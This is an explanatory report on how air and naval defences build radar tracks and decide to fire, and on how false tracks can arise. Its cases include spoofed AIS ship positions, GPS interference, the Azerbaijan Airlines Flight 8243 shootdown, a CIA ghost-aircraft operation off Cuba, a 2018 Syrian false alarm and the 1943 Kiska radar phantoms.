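# False sensor tracks and unintended fire by air and naval defences

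## How sensor data becomes a decision to fire

Air and naval defences are the radars, computers, missiles and guns that armed forces use to shoot down aircraft and missiles heading for a ship, a base or a city. Bode and Watts (2021) report in *Meaning-less Human Control* that at least 89 states operate them. The crew seldom sees its target directly and instead sees a track, which is a computer's running record of the position, course, speed and identity of one supposed object. The computer builds the track from radar and other sensor reports, and it can make mistakes. A track may have the wrong identity or correspond to no real object.

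Errors like these happen by accident. Whether someone could also cause one on purpose, and so drive a defence into firing with synthetic or spoofed data, is a separate question. (Spoofing means sending false signals that a receiver takes for true ones. Jamming only drowns the true ones out.)

Crews often have very little time to check a track. Course slides on the Patriot missile system from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) give flight times of three to four minutes for Iraq's Al Samoud missile and six to seven for its Al Hussein. At sea, crews can have far less time. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper said in 2024 that the missiles Yemen's Houthi forces were firing at ships in the Red Sea took about 75 seconds from launch to impact, and that a destroyer's captain had "about 9 to 15 seconds" of that to decide. The Palestine Chronicle quotes those figures from his interview with CBS. CBS News's own article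 on Cooper and the Red Sea mission says less precisely that crews often have "only seconds". Nobody can confirm a missile by eye in that time, at that distance, perhaps at night. Yet Vergun (2024), in *Admiral*, quotes Rear Admiral Fred Pyle as saying of the same campaign that crews "have to get it right every single time".

### Patriot, Aegis and close-in guns

Three kinds of defence come up again and again in the public record.

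Patriot is a land-based missile system used by 18 countries and is the U.S. Army's primary air and missile defence, according to CSIS's *Patriot* page. The Army first wanted it to use against aircraft, and later versions can also engage ballistic missiles, which arc high and fall steeply on their target, and cruise missiles, which fly like small aircraft. According to the U.S. Army's (2020) field manual on air and missile defence, a battery, the basic firing unit, has a radar, command and control equipment, and six launching stations with 4 to 16 missiles each, depending on the type of missile. A battery has some 70 to 90 soldiers, but as few as three run the engagement, from a control station that operates the radar and launchers remotely.

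Aegis is the combat system of the U.S. Navy's destroyers and cruisers. *Overview of Platforms and Combat Systems* (Bath, 2020) calls these ships the Navy's most capable air defence units. Their capability comes from long-range radars that can do several jobs at once, a large stock of different missiles and jammers, and the computer programs that connect sensors to weapons. An Aegis ship can defend other ships and large areas as well as itself. Aegis Ashore, a land-based version in Europe, defends against ballistic missiles.

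Close-in guns are the last layer, fast-firing guns that a ship uses to defend itself against whatever has got past the defensive missiles. The best known is the American Phalanx. Bode and Watts cite an estimate that more than 45 states have a total of 2,000 shipborne close-in weapons, and a figure of over 850 Phalanx guns built by 2017. The U.S. Army uses a land version of Phalanx against rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. The layers overlap, and DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for weapons testing, lists the close-in gun as a component of Aegis.

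### One aircraft, from detection to firing

These weapons differ in size and range, but they all follow much the same sequence. The U.S. Army manual lists the steps as surveil, detect, track and identify, evaluate the threat and assign a weapon, engage, and assess. Naval engineers group these steps into detect, control and engage. Suppose an unknown aircraft is about 40 km from a defended base and flying towards it.

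A radar picks up an echo. The Army manual describes this stage, detection, as the perception of an object "of possible military interest" that nobody has yet recognised. The echo gives a measured position at one moment, but it may not show what the object is. More reports follow from the same radar, and perhaps from other radars, ships or aircraft that share their data over a radio network.

The computer now has to work out which reports come from the same object, a step engineers call association. This is easy with one aircraft in an empty sky but harder when several objects fly close together or turn without warning. Reports from other units can also be hard to match because they may arrive late or use a slightly different measure of position. Bath's test of success is that there should be as many tracks as objects, and each track should correspond to one physical object.

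Once the computer has assigned a new report to a track, it uses the report to correct the track. It does not simply replace the old position with the new one, because every measurement contains some error. It first predicts where the aircraft ought to be by now, given its last known position and speed. Then it moves that prediction part of the way towards what the radar measured:

new estimate = prediction + weight × (measurement − prediction)

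The weight, which engineers call the filter gain, is a number between 0 and 1. Bath explains that a small weight keeps the track steady despite random measurement error, but the track lags when the aircraft turns. With a large weight, the track follows the turn but takes in more of the error. Most combat systems therefore filter the same measurements in more than one way, producing a steadier track for predicting far ahead and a more responsive one for pointing equipment at the target.

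Suppose the computer predicts a range of 40.0 km, the radar measures 39.6 km, and the weight is 0.5. The difference is −0.4 km, half of that is −0.2 km, and the new estimate is 39.8 km. The computer repeats the calculation for range, direction and height with each new report.

So far the track shows where the aircraft is and how it is moving. The next step, identification, uses different evidence. The combat system holds a set of rules, which the U.S. Navy calls doctrine, that define what evidence is enough to classify a track as friendly or hostile in the current circumstances. Some of that evidence is the aircraft's behaviour. Bode and Watts describe how a defence compares a target's path and speed with zones where the defence may fire. Planners draw up these zones with the routes of civil and friendly military aircraft in mind.

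Another part comes from IFF (identification friend or foe). The defence sends a coded radio question, and equipment aboard a friendly aircraft replies in code. A correct answer is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly. A missing answer is much harder to interpret, because an enemy will not answer, but neither will a friendly aircraft whose equipment has failed. According to the MIT slides, when the IFF result was inconclusive, a Patriot crew could check the track's flight history or ask other sources such as AWACS, aircraft that carry a large surveillance radar.

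The Army manual divides identification further. Classification determines the track's type, such as a cruise missile. Discrimination separates real objects of interest from everything else, including decoys, which are physical objects or material that an enemy releases to look like something else to a sensor.

If the aircraft still looks hostile, the defence has to rank it. The computer and crew estimate what it is heading for, where and when it would strike, and which launcher or gun is best placed to stop it. When there are many tracks, the defence uses this ranking to decide which to deal with first. The radar then measures the chosen target more often, because most weapons need a more exact track than ordinary surveillance provides.

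Someone then has to authorise the shot under the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when and on whose authority a force may fire. In the Army manual, the "kill chain" is the line of commanders who can give permission. When there are few threats, a commander well above the battery generally holds that authority. In a heavy attack by aircraft and missiles together, the senior air defence commander may pass it down, even to a single battery. On a warship in the Red Sea, the captain decided, according to Cooper.

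After launch, the missile flies towards the point where the computer predicts the aircraft will be. Many missiles need updated track data from the ground or the ship for at least part of the flight. Near the end, a missile may switch to its own seeker. Hawley (2017) notes in *Patriot Wars* that a Patriot operator can still abort the missile at this stage. If the missile reaches its target, the crew checks the result and decides whether to fire again.

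### Semi-automatic and automatic modes

Patriot has two firing modes, according to Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the system for more than 35 years. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The Army manual calls semi-automatic mode "manual", although the computer still finds and follows the targets and recommends which to engage. *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, a naval training text, describes a similar choice in a self-defence system for warships, which either displays a recommendation to its operators or, in automatic mode, fires the weapons itself.

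A Patriot crew may use different firing modes depending on what the track appears to be. The 2020 manual allows crews to engage aircraft, helicopters, drones and cruise missiles only in manual mode, a restriction intended to reduce the risk of friendly fire. Operators may choose either mode for ballistic missiles and for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions, and according to the manual they typically choose automatic. Identification therefore determines whether a person must approve the launch, as well as whether the target is treated as friend or enemy.

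The case for automatic fire against missiles rests mainly on time. A ballistic missile leaves a few minutes at most for detection, tracking, prediction and launch, and a late interceptor is useless. Hawley, who is no enthusiast for automation, agrees that the details of such an engagement are too complex and too quick for a person to take part in directly, and that a large salvo could overwhelm operators who tried. Jones, Kress and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)*, divided the time that an incoming threat allows among the steps of the chain and simulated the result. People made the decisions in their low-stress scenario and had computer help in the moderate ones, while the high-stress scenario was fully automated.

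Hawley objects to the origins of Patriot's automatic mode. An engineer at the manufacturer told him that its logic was adapted from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few things fly there that a defender would want to avoid hitting, and in a nuclear war commanders would have accepted a great deal of risk. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft, where misclassification is much more likely. Hawley calls the logic "brittle", meaning that it copes badly with unusual or ambiguous situations. He also complains that the mode is nearly all-or-nothing and gives operators few chances to influence an engagement once it is under way.

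Whether the operator's permission provides meaningful control in either mode is open to dispute. Bode and Watts describe the operator in automatic mode as holding a time-limited veto. They argue that the two modes can become alike in practice, because an operator who must approve a shot within seconds, on the computer's recommendation, does not obviously do more than one who can cancel it. Official statements do not always clarify the operator's role. Bode and Watts quote a 2014 British government statement that even with Phalanx "a human is required to authorise weapons release". Since Phalanx can detect and fire on targets by itself once in automatic mode, that authorisation may amount to switching the mode on.

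The two modes still differ, because an operator who has to approve firing can use information from outside the track, such as a voice report from another unit or knowledge of who is flying that day. However, missile defence leaves little time to do this.

### Three ways for a track to be wrong

The chain can go wrong at the identity or at the existence of the object, and people often run the two together.

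A misidentification is a wrong label applied to a real object. The standard example is a crew mistaking an airliner for a fighter. The radar correctly shows an object at the displayed position, so the fault lies in the identification step or with the people who acted on it.

A spurious track is one that the system shows where there is no real object. It arises by accident, for instance from interference between radars or a software fault. American engineers measure spurious tracks separately from wrong labels, since an air picture can have either problem without the other. The standards Bath lists for a good air picture include being "clear", which means having no ambiguous or spurious tracks, and accurate identification, which means that every object on it has the right label.

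A fabricated track, like a spurious one, has no object behind it, but somebody has made it on purpose. The two might look the same on the screen. The difference matters when weighing evidence, because we can infer very little from the frequency of accidents about how often a deliberate attempt would succeed, or whether anyone has tried. A decoy's track is not fabricated in this sense, because a decoy is a real object in the air and the radar correctly detects it.

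Military writing on deception mostly deals with the danger that a defence will fail to fire when it should. The Army manual says that enemies are likely to use jamming and spoofing, but it describes their aim as hampering a defence's ability to detect or engage a threat. It covers shots that a crew should never have fired mainly as friendly fire, caused by mistakes among one's own side.

The famous cases were accidents. In 1988 the crew of USS Vincennes mistook Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner, for a fighter. In Iraq in 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado after the system misclassified the jet as an anti-radiation missile. The loss of an American F/A-18 to another Patriot unit in the same war is harder to classify because accounts of it differ. Kelsey Atherton, in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, writes that the aircraft was misidentified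 as a ballistic missile. Hawley writes that interference had produced a false missile track, and that the interceptor then found the F/A-18 instead.

More recently, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down one of the U.S. Navy's own F/A-18s. TWZ's *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships* discusses the shootdown alongside wider problems with equipment breakdowns and inexperienced sailors. None of these shootdowns is known to have involved deliberately fabricated data. They are evidence of how crews and computers handle wrong data once it reaches them, but not of whether an outsider could have planted it.

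## False ship and aircraft positions from spoofed broadcasts

Somebody has planted false positions on the widely watched public map of the world's shipping. The map comes from the Automatic Identification System (AIS), through which ships broadcast their positions by radio. The International Maritime Organization requires AIS on passenger ships and on other vessels above 300 gross tons. Each unit gets its position from satellite navigation, usually GPS, and broadcasts it with the ship's identity, course and speed to anyone in range. Nearby ships use the broadcasts to avoid collisions. Shore stations and satellites also collect them, and tracking companies publish them on websites.

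The aircraft counterpart of AIS is ADS-B (Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast). Radar measures an aircraft's position from its echo, but ADS-B and AIS only relay what the sender reports, so their accuracy depends on the sender's honesty and navigation equipment. Someone can report a ship that does not exist, or an honest crew's GPS receiver can pick up false satellite signals. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues, 2026) explains that in the second case, the ship's navigation system calculates a wrong position and its AIS unit broadcasts it.

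A false position might therefore lead to a clash in two ways. People watching a map might see a craft that does not exist, such as a foreign warship inside their territorial waters, and react to it. Or a real ship or aircraft might stray into defended space because its crew is wrong about where it is. The defenders' radar would then correctly show an intruder, and the danger would be that they misidentified it.

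### Warships that were somewhere else

The best evidence of the first kind comes from *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks*, published in 2021 by Global Fishing Watch. Bjorn Bergman, who wrote it, was a data analyst for that environmental group and another, SkyTruth. He had often seen bad AIS data, including ships that appeared to cross Antarctica or circle in the Utah desert, but it had come from real ships on the water broadcasting the wrong coordinates. Then a Swedish newspaper reported that AIS had shown nine Swedish naval vessels apparently on manoeuvres on 4 and 5 February 2021, and that the navy had confirmed the positions were false. These ships seemed not to have been broadcasting at all, and at first Bergman could not tell the false positions from genuine ones.

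Bergman found that the false Swedish tracks shared a pattern in the AIS message data other than the name and position shown on a map. He searched a global AIS database for the same pattern between 27 August 2020 and 15 July 2021. He found matching tracks for nearly 100 naval vessels, mostly in the Baltic and other northern European waters, with some recent cases in the Black Sea.

A shared pattern only raises suspicion, so Bergman looked for satellite images of the ships' AIS positions taken at the reported times. The European Space Agency publishes optical images and radar images, which work through cloud. He found suitable images for 15 vessels from seven countries, and in every case the reported ship was missing. He also checked the same vessels at times when their AIS looked normal, and each time a ship was there. This makes it unlikely that the satellites had failed to detect the warships.

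One of the 15 was the USNS Bruce C. Heezen, an American survey vessel 100 metres long. AIS showed it sailing through the North Sea towards the Baltic on 18 September 2020, but the radar image for that day shows only two fishing trawlers nearby, 35 and 27 metres long. The false track entered the Baltic on 23 September. Four days later the Heezen broadcast a position near the coast of Virginia, which Bergman believes was genuine. The ship could not have got there from the Baltic in four days. Another false track showed the British aircraft carrier HMS Queen Elizabeth about 20 miles off Ireland with five other British, Dutch and Belgian warships. The satellite image showed none of the six, and photographs and news articles placed them in port elsewhere.

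The other 80 or so vessels remain suspected cases. Most of their tracks are probably false, but this is an extrapolation from the suspect tracks Bergman could check, all of which proved false. One suspected case is the destroyer USS Roosevelt, which AIS showed four nautical miles (about 7 km) inside Russian territorial waters near Kaliningrad on 26 November 2020. The apparent visit was too short for a satellite to have caught it. Bergman doubts the visit happened because the track has the same pattern as the false tracks, and because a real American intrusion there would very likely have caused a Russian reaction and made the news.

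On 18 and 19 June 2021, AIS falsely showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and a Dutch frigate, HNLMS Evertsen, leaving Odessa in Ukraine and sailing to the Russian naval base at Sevastopol in occupied Crimea. A live webcam showed both ships still tied up in Odessa, some 300 km away, as Bateman reported for Euronews in *HMS Defender*.

Four days later the Defender did sail past Crimea. By Bergman's account it went about 1.8 nautical miles inside the 12-mile limit that Russia claims, on a normal course. Russia said that its forces had fired warning shots and dropped bombs in the ship's path, which Britain denied. None of the published evidence connects the false voyage to this confrontation. Russian aircraft were shadowing the real ship, and whatever Russian forces did was in response to it.

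Nobody has established who made the tracks. Anonymous defence sources suggested Russian involvement after the Defender case, and the BBC's *Warship positions faked including UK aircraft carrier* reported that some experts also suspected Russia. Bergman told the BBC that there was "a clear focus" on placing ships in Russian waters or off occupied Crimea, and that all but two of the vessels belonged to NATO members or their allies. The other two were Russian warships that appeared to enter Ukrainian and Polish waters. The motive is also uncertain. Anders Puck Nielsen, a naval analyst at the Royal Danish Defence College, suspected that someone was signalling to the British and Dutch crews that their plans were known. Bergman also considered that someone might be testing whether such tracks would pass as real, or trying to spread distrust of public AIS data.

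### From the public map to the firing decision

Britain's Ministry of Defence told the BBC that the false positions had no "operational impact" on the Queen Elizabeth's group, but added that any manipulation of AIS "could result in a serious incident". The first statement is plausible, because the crews of the six ships always knew where they were. Anyone the tracks fooled would have been in another country's navy or coastal defences, and the ministry could hardly speak for them.

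Bergman's evidence suggests that the false warships existed mainly in the data that reaches websites and analysts. Shore stations had supplied all the suspect positions, and satellites had picked up none of them. One station in Poland had apparently received a broadcast from a ship near Kiel, more than 300 miles away and well beyond normal range. Bergman did not know how the false positions had entered the data. He thought they did not directly compromise collision avoidance, which suggests that the crews of nearby ships were not seeing the false warships on their displays.

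Even if a phantom ship did appear on a warship's AIS display, it would be unlikely to draw fire. Air defences fire at aircraft and missiles, and a ship's AIS broadcast indicates neither. A crew considering an attack on a ship would also have their own radar, which would show empty water where AIS showed a destroyer, much as satellite radar had for Bergman.

Lord West, a former head of the Royal Navy, told the BBC that the military impact was limited. He said AIS was useful mainly for showing captains the commercial ships they needed to protect or track, and that warships "in times of tension and war would never use AIS". The Defender, however, was broadcasting AIS as it passed Crimea at a tense moment. Bergman thinks it probably did so to show that it was exercising the right of innocent passage, which allows a foreign warship to cross territorial waters without stopping or threatening anyone.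 He points out that a silent ship would have been easier to misrepresent, because a false track could have shown it closer to the shore or manoeuvring aggressively with no genuine broadcast to contradict it.

Bergman worried mainly that false tracks would mislead people rather than weapons. He told the BBC that a false track could "create or support a false narrative about where warships are operating", and wrote in his own article that it might serve to justify an attack. False data could plausibly contribute to a shot this way, but only slowly and indirectly, because a government would have to believe the story, or pretend to, and then give orders. Neither Bergman nor the ministry reported that any force had prepared to fire, or even moved a ship, because of the false tracks.

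Raymaker and colleagues describe a similar case involving the Hyperion, a tanker under Western sanctions for carrying Russian oil, whose AIS repeatedly put it inland near Vladivostok. They conclude that the Hyperion was probably falsifying its own position, because other ships on the same route had no such trouble. They argue that the deception was meant for regulators and commodity trackers who follow ships from far away, since people in the port could see the tanker.

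### Real ships with the wrong position

With satellite-navigation spoofing, the false position also appears on the ship's own chart. The chart and the AIS broadcast agree only because both rely on the same receiver. Engineers call this a common-cause error, in which one false input makes several displays or checks wrong at once. The ship itself goes off course only if the crew or the autopilot steers by the false position.

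GPS spoofing of ships has become common in some waters. The Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation (RNTF), an American group that campaigns for backups to GPS, says in *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026) that it discovered and publicised wide-area spoofing of ships in the Black Sea in 2017. Raymaker and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology have since made what they describe as the first global measurement, using AIS data from more than 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025.

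The method starts with the same predict-and-correct calculation that a combat system uses to maintain a track. It flags a freighter whose broadcasts place it many kilometres from its predicted position or show it crossing dry land. A single flagged ship could have a broken transmitter or a captain who is falsifying its position. The second step therefore looks for places where many unrelated ships are flagged at the same time, since interference over an area affects every ship in it. A typical zone included ships from 30 different flag states, which makes it very unlikely that the crews were all falsifying their own positions.

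Raymaker and colleagues found 31 such zones. In 13 of them, outside evidence such as incident reports or earlier documented spoofing in the region supports the finding. These 13 are in the Black Sea, the Red Sea, the Strait of Hormuz, the seas of East Asia and the waters off Gaza. Another nine, including zones in the Baltic and North Sea, the Gulf of Mexico and the Panama Canal, have distinctive patterns but no outside confirmation. Raymaker and colleagues consider the evidence of spoofing strong in these 22 zones and only suggestive in the other nine. To check for false alarms, they ran the method on 22 of the world's busiest ports, none with reported spoofing, and it flagged fewer than 1% of vessels at each port.

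They recorded 17,936 episodes on 2,663 vessels, totalling 31,328 hours. Those vessels were under 1% of the ships they examined, and half of the episodes lasted 40 minutes or less. The number of ships depends heavily on how strict the test is. In the Black Sea, the worst-affected region, the count is 902 under their strict criterion and 2,297 under a looser one that counts any single implausible point. For the Gulf of Mexico the range is 13 to 1,196, so any total quoted for that zone should state which criterion was used.

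AIS data cannot show who was transmitting, or why. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* suggests some explanations, including one about Gaza that bears directly on air defence. Dozens of ships off the coast appeared to jump to the same spot at Queen Alia airport in Jordan, in bursts that coincided with escalations in the fighting. Because no navigator would believe that a ship was at an airport, Raymaker and colleagues suspect that the interference was meant for drones or other aircraft and affected the ships incidentally. The timing fits, but the war had major events nearly every week, so a burst of interference would often fall close to one by chance. The paper treats this explanation as a hypothesis that still needs to be confirmed by radio measurements or accounts from the operators.

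Other sources suggest that the problem continued through 2025 and into 2026, though their figures are hard to compare. Windward's *GPS Jamming is Now a Mainstream Maritime Threat* reports that GPS jamming affected over 13,000 vessels in the second quarter of 2025. Windward sells ship-tracking services, and its total covers a different period and a different kind of event from Georgia Tech's. Polish researchers working for a security firm found that interference near Kaliningrad had shifted from spoofing towards jamming, according to heise online's *Study*. Crews will usually notice when jamming makes them lose their position, but may not notice when they are following a false one because of spoofing.

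*SeaSpoofFinder* (2026), which describes a separate tool for searching AIS data, also reports recurrent patterns in the Baltic that are consistent with large-scale spoofing. The tool flagged events around Amsterdam, Stockholm and Fort Lauderdale that may be faults in the data, so a strange track alone is not proof of spoofing. In March 2026, after the war in Iran had begun, Georgia Tech (2026) warned that ships could suddenly appear, to their own navigators and to others, to be somewhere they were not. Raymaker and colleagues had found sustained interference in the Strait of Hormuz more than a year before the war.

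### Long Beach and the MSC Antonia

Interference also happens far from any war, and sometimes a country causes it in its own waters. Late on 29 January 2026, seven ships approaching the Port of Long Beach in California told the local traffic service by radio that their GPS had failed. Haley and Goward (2026), in *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping*, reconstructed the event from AIS, aircraft reports and government reference stations. The reported positions of at least seven vessels had jumped, and one container ship briefly appeared to be travelling at more than 100 knots. Another ship's AIS went silent for nearly an hour. ADS-B broadcasts from aircraft over the nearby Channel Islands showed similar problems.

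The trouble lasted about an hour, in clear weather, and every affected ship reached port safely. Six days later, the local harbour safety committee's minutes listed a GPS testing event as the likely cause. Haley, a retired harbour pilot, and Goward, the president of RNTF, think the most likely source was a scheduled test at a military range on that coast, but write that the data does not make this certain. They describe the position jumps as consistent with spoofing or some other disruption.

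The Long Beach incident mainly shows how crews react when the fault is obvious. Several crews noticed at once and reported it. Ship positions that jumped about at 100 knots were plainly false, and traffic managers knew within the hour that the problem was with GPS rather than the ships.

The container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea in May 2025 and stayed there for more than five weeks. Raymaker and colleagues report that the grounding has been attributed to GPS spoofing, and their own data gives this some support. Before the ship grounded, its AIS track had shifted onto a false straight line. They found that other ships' tracks had shifted onto lines at the same latitude in January 2025, matching to the fifth decimal place of a degree, or about a metre. One of these ships was the bulk carrier Charmous, on 21 January, and at least 11 vessels near it showed the same displacement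 at the same time.

A match that close is strong evidence that the same interference, or at least the same false coordinates, had been affecting ships in the area for months. The interference is well documented, and the Antonia's grounding has been attributed to it. But to establish that spoofing caused the grounding, an investigator would need to know which position the crew were steering by, when they noticed a problem and what else they could see.

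The Antonia ran aground, but the same kind of error could take a ship across a defended boundary. Territorial waters extend 12 nautical miles (about 22 km) from the shore, and some of the false lines in the Red Sea ran for tens of kilometres. A crew who believed such a position could cross the limit without knowing it, and might then give the wrong coordinates in good faith when challenged by radio. None of the ships in these accounts came under fire for this reason. The one recent disaster that involved both navigation trouble and air-defence fire happened to an airliner.

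### Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243

On 25 December 2024, an Embraer 190 of Azerbaijan Airlines left Baku for Grozny, in southern Russia, with 67 people aboard. It crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of them. Kazakhstan is leading the investigation because the crash happened on its territory, and it issued a preliminary report in February 2025. Azerbaijan's transport ministry summarised the report in AZERTAC's *Brief of the preliminary report of the investigation*.

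According to that summary, the aircraft was airworthy and lost its GPS signals in Russian airspace, then again above Grozny. The crew tried twice to land in bad weather and failed, so the captain decided to return to Baku. The cockpit recorder then picked up two noises from outside, 24 seconds apart. Four seconds after the first noise, one of the aircraft's three hydraulic systems failed. The other two failed within half a minute, and the crew lost the main flight controls. Investigators found holes in the fuselage, most of them towards the tail, and foreign objects in the wreckage. Eight minutes after the crew lost the controls, a controller passed Grozny the code word "Kovyor" ("carpet"), which Russia uses when it clears civil aircraft from an area.

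In their interim statement of December 2025, Kazakhstan's investigators wrote that fragments of a warhead had "presumably" caused the damage, but that they could not establish what the fragments belonged to. Tengrinews' *AZAL plane crash near Aktau* adds that the investigators had recovered the data from the aircraft's two GPS units and were still analysing it.

Russia has been more specific about where the missiles came from. In the Kremlin's transcript of 9 October, *Meeting with President of Azerbaijan Ilham Aliyev* (2025), President Vladimir Putin said that Russian forces had been tracking three Ukrainian drones that night and that the air-defence system had suffered "technical malfunctions". He said two missiles had exploded near the airliner, perhaps ten metres away, and may have self-destructed. Putin did not mention navigation interference. In April 2026 the two countries announced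 a settlement that included compensation. *Joint Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2026), published by Azerbaijan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives their agreed wording, which attributes the crash to the "unintended operation of an air defense system" in Russian airspace.

Both governments accept that a Russian air-defence system brought the aircraft down, but why it fired is still unclear. "Unintended operation" could describe a launch that nobody ordered. If read loosely, it could also describe a missile that a crew fired at a drone but that exploded near an airliner, or a crew's mistake about what they were shooting at. Putin's reference to malfunctions does not establish which of these happened, and only some of them involve a wrong track.

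The official summaries do not name the weapon, but *Kazakhstan completes AZAL plane expert reviews, finalizing technical findings*, from the Azerbaijani news agency Report, attributes the hit to a Pantsir-S, a Russian short-range air-defence system. It also says that electronic warfare had cut off the aircraft's communications and made it vanish from radar. Another Azerbaijani outlet, Minval, published an anonymous letter with a statement supposedly signed by a Russian air-defence officer, who claimed to have fired on orders from the defence ministry. MCAC's *New evidence suggests Russian forces shot down Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243* (2025) repeats that claim along with the letter's complaints about faulty communications equipment. Nobody has publicly verified the letter, but if the claim is true, somebody decided to fire, which would be hard to reconcile with the agreed wording.

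The published facts do not fit the second route to a clash, in which a misled crew strays somewhere it should not be. The investigators recorded a loss of GPS signal, which is what jamming produces, and have not announced that the aircraft received a false position. The aircraft was over Grozny, its scheduled destination, and had already tried to land there twice. The preliminary report advised airlines to assess the risk of flying to regions with recorded GPS losses, but *Kazakhstan advises assessing risks of flights*, published by TASS, notes that the report gave no reason for the advice.

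A simpler explanation is that the interference and the missiles were both part of a defence against drones. Militaries jam satellite navigation to throw drones off course, and fire at those that keep coming. No official finding has confirmed this for Grozny, but Raymaker and colleagues suspect something similar off Gaza. If this explanation is right, navigation trouble and air-defence fire will tend to occur at the same time and place whether or not one causes the other. An investigator therefore cannot assume that a loss of GPS led to missile fire, although a pilot who loses GPS near a war has good reason to worry about missiles.

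Interference could still have contributed less directly. An airliner that has lost GPS may broadcast an unreliable position over ADS-B, or none, leaving anyone who relies on those broadcasts to recognise civil traffic with less information. It is not publicly known whether the air-defence crew near Grozny used such data.

Kazakhstan's deputy prime minister, Kanat Bozumbayev, has said that the expert assessments, including technical work on GPS tracking and navigation, are complete and that final conclusions should follow within months, according to The Astana Times' *AZAL Plane Crash Investigation Near Aktau Enters Final Stage*. The GPS units may show whether the receivers lost the true signal or took in a false one. The records of the Russian unit that fired are more likely to show the reason for the launch, but they may be harder to get. OC Media's *Kazakhstan’s interim report finds ‘warhead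 elements’ caused Azerbaijan Airlines crash* reports that by December 2025 the head of Russia's Investigative Committee had written to Azerbaijan to say that its criminal case was closed.

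## False contacts on military radars and warning screens

Unlike AIS and ADS-B, a military radar takes its own measurements, so a false contact on its screen is much closer to a decision to fire. Several cases have become public, and most were accidents, as far as anyone knows. In the early 1960s, however, the CIA deliberately made Soviet radars show aircraft that did not exist.

### The ghost aircraft off Cuba

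The CIA was building a spy plane, the OXCART, that it hoped Soviet radars would be unable to detect. The agency needed to know how faint a target those radars could pick up and how good their operators were. Eugene Poteat, a CIA engineer, devised a project called PALLADIUM to find out. The Americans presented the radars with a false aircraft and listened to the defenders' communications to learn whether anyone had noticed it. Poteat (2014), in *Scientific and Technical Intelligence*, recalls one operation during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

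The team was aboard an American destroyer off Cuba. On radar, the team's ghost looked like a U.S. fighter about to fly over the island, and the team expected the Soviet crews there to track it and ready their anti-aircraft missiles. Cuban fighters chased the ghost, which stayed just ahead of them. The listeners then heard a Cuban pilot tell his controllers that he had the intruder in sight and was about to make a firing pass. Poteat nodded to the engineer, who switched the system off.

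Poteat published this recollection about half a century later and tells it partly as a funny story. The broad outline is credible, since he ran the operation and had no obvious reason to invent it. The pilot's words are harder to accept because there was nothing for him to see, and Poteat does not explain them. The pilot may have spotted another aircraft or a light in the sky, or talked himself into seeing what his controllers had told him was there. The story may also have become exaggerated in retelling.

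Even without the pilot's words, the episode is the best evidence in the public record on whether fabricated data could make a defence fire. Somebody deliberately created a false track, and the defenders believed it and sent armed aircraft after it. Poteat came away thinking that the Soviet radars were excellent and their operators proficient, so poor training does not explain the mistake.

Nobody fired, and Poteat mentions no missile launch from the ground. The Americans wanted to measure the 1962 radars, not to provoke a shot. Gunfire at the ghost would have hit nothing. The team worried more about what the Cubans and Soviets might do to the destroyer, since Cuban fighters had fired on a Liberian-registered freighter the day before.

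### Syria, 17 April 2018

Early on 17 April 2018, Syrian air defences fired at what state media first reported as a raid, but the Syrian military later said that no attack had happened. According to MPR News' *False alarm, not outside attack, sets off Syria air defenses*, a Syrian outlet said that six missiles had targeted the Shayrat air base in Homs province and that the defences had shot down most of them. State television showed what it said were pictures of one interception. A media outlet run by Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia allied with the Syrian government, reported three more missiles shot down on their way to an air base near Damascus.

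Hours later the state news agency, SANA, withdrew the story. DW's *Syrian media retracts claim of missile attack* (2018) quotes its military source as saying that "a false alarm that Syrian air space had been penetrated" had set off the sirens and the firing of several missiles, and that there had been no external attack. The Syrian Observatory for Human Rights, a monitoring group based in Britain, had reported big explosions near Shayrat and two bases near Damascus, but the defence's own missiles could have caused them.

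An anonymous commander in the military alliance backing the Syrian government gave a different explanation. He blamed "a joint electronic attack" by Israel and the United States on the Syrian radar system and said Russian experts had dealt with the problem, according to Reuters' *Syria says false alarm set off its air defences* (2018). The Pentagon said the American military was not active in the area at the time. An Israeli military spokesman declined to comment, as Israel usually did about Syria.

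If the commander was right, outsiders caused a modern air defence to fire missiles at nothing. But his claim is the only published evidence for this, and he had an obvious reason to blame outsiders rather than a mistake by his allies' crews. He also did not say what the electronic attack consisted of. The phrase could cover jamming, an intrusion into the radar's computers or fabricated tracks.

The published accounts do not establish that a radar showed anything. An alarm could have begun with a spurious track, a real aircraft that a crew misidentified, or a mistaken report from another unit. The crews had good reason to be nervous. The United States, Britain and France had bombed Syria three days earlier. The week before that, an air strike that Syria blamed on Israel had killed four Iranian military personnel at another base in Homs.

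The cause remains unproven. A real raid that Syria later denied is also possible, but it seems less likely because the government had already announced a successful defence, with pictures, and it is hard to see what it gained by admitting to a false alarm instead.

### Radar phantoms off Kiska

An older case has a much fuller official record. On the night of 26 July 1943, two American task groups were sailing together near Kiska, an Alaskan island that Japanese forces had occupied. They made a radar contact about 90 miles southwest of the island and opened fire at ranges of 12,000 to 20,000 yards (11 to 18 km). *Softening Up Kiska*, a chapter of the U.S. Navy's narrative of the Aleutians campaign, reports that the heavy ships of one group fired 518 14-inch shells, 485 8-inch shells and about a hundred smaller ones.

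The crews believed they were in a battle. According to Time magazine, lookouts reported flares and star shells from the unseen Japanese ships, while radar operators called in corrections for apparent near misses. The American ships were also firing star shells, which light up the sea at night, so the lookouts may well have been seeing their own side's. The shooting lasted 45 minutes, but the star shells never revealed a target and nobody fired back. Ships and aircraft searched the area in daylight and found nothing.

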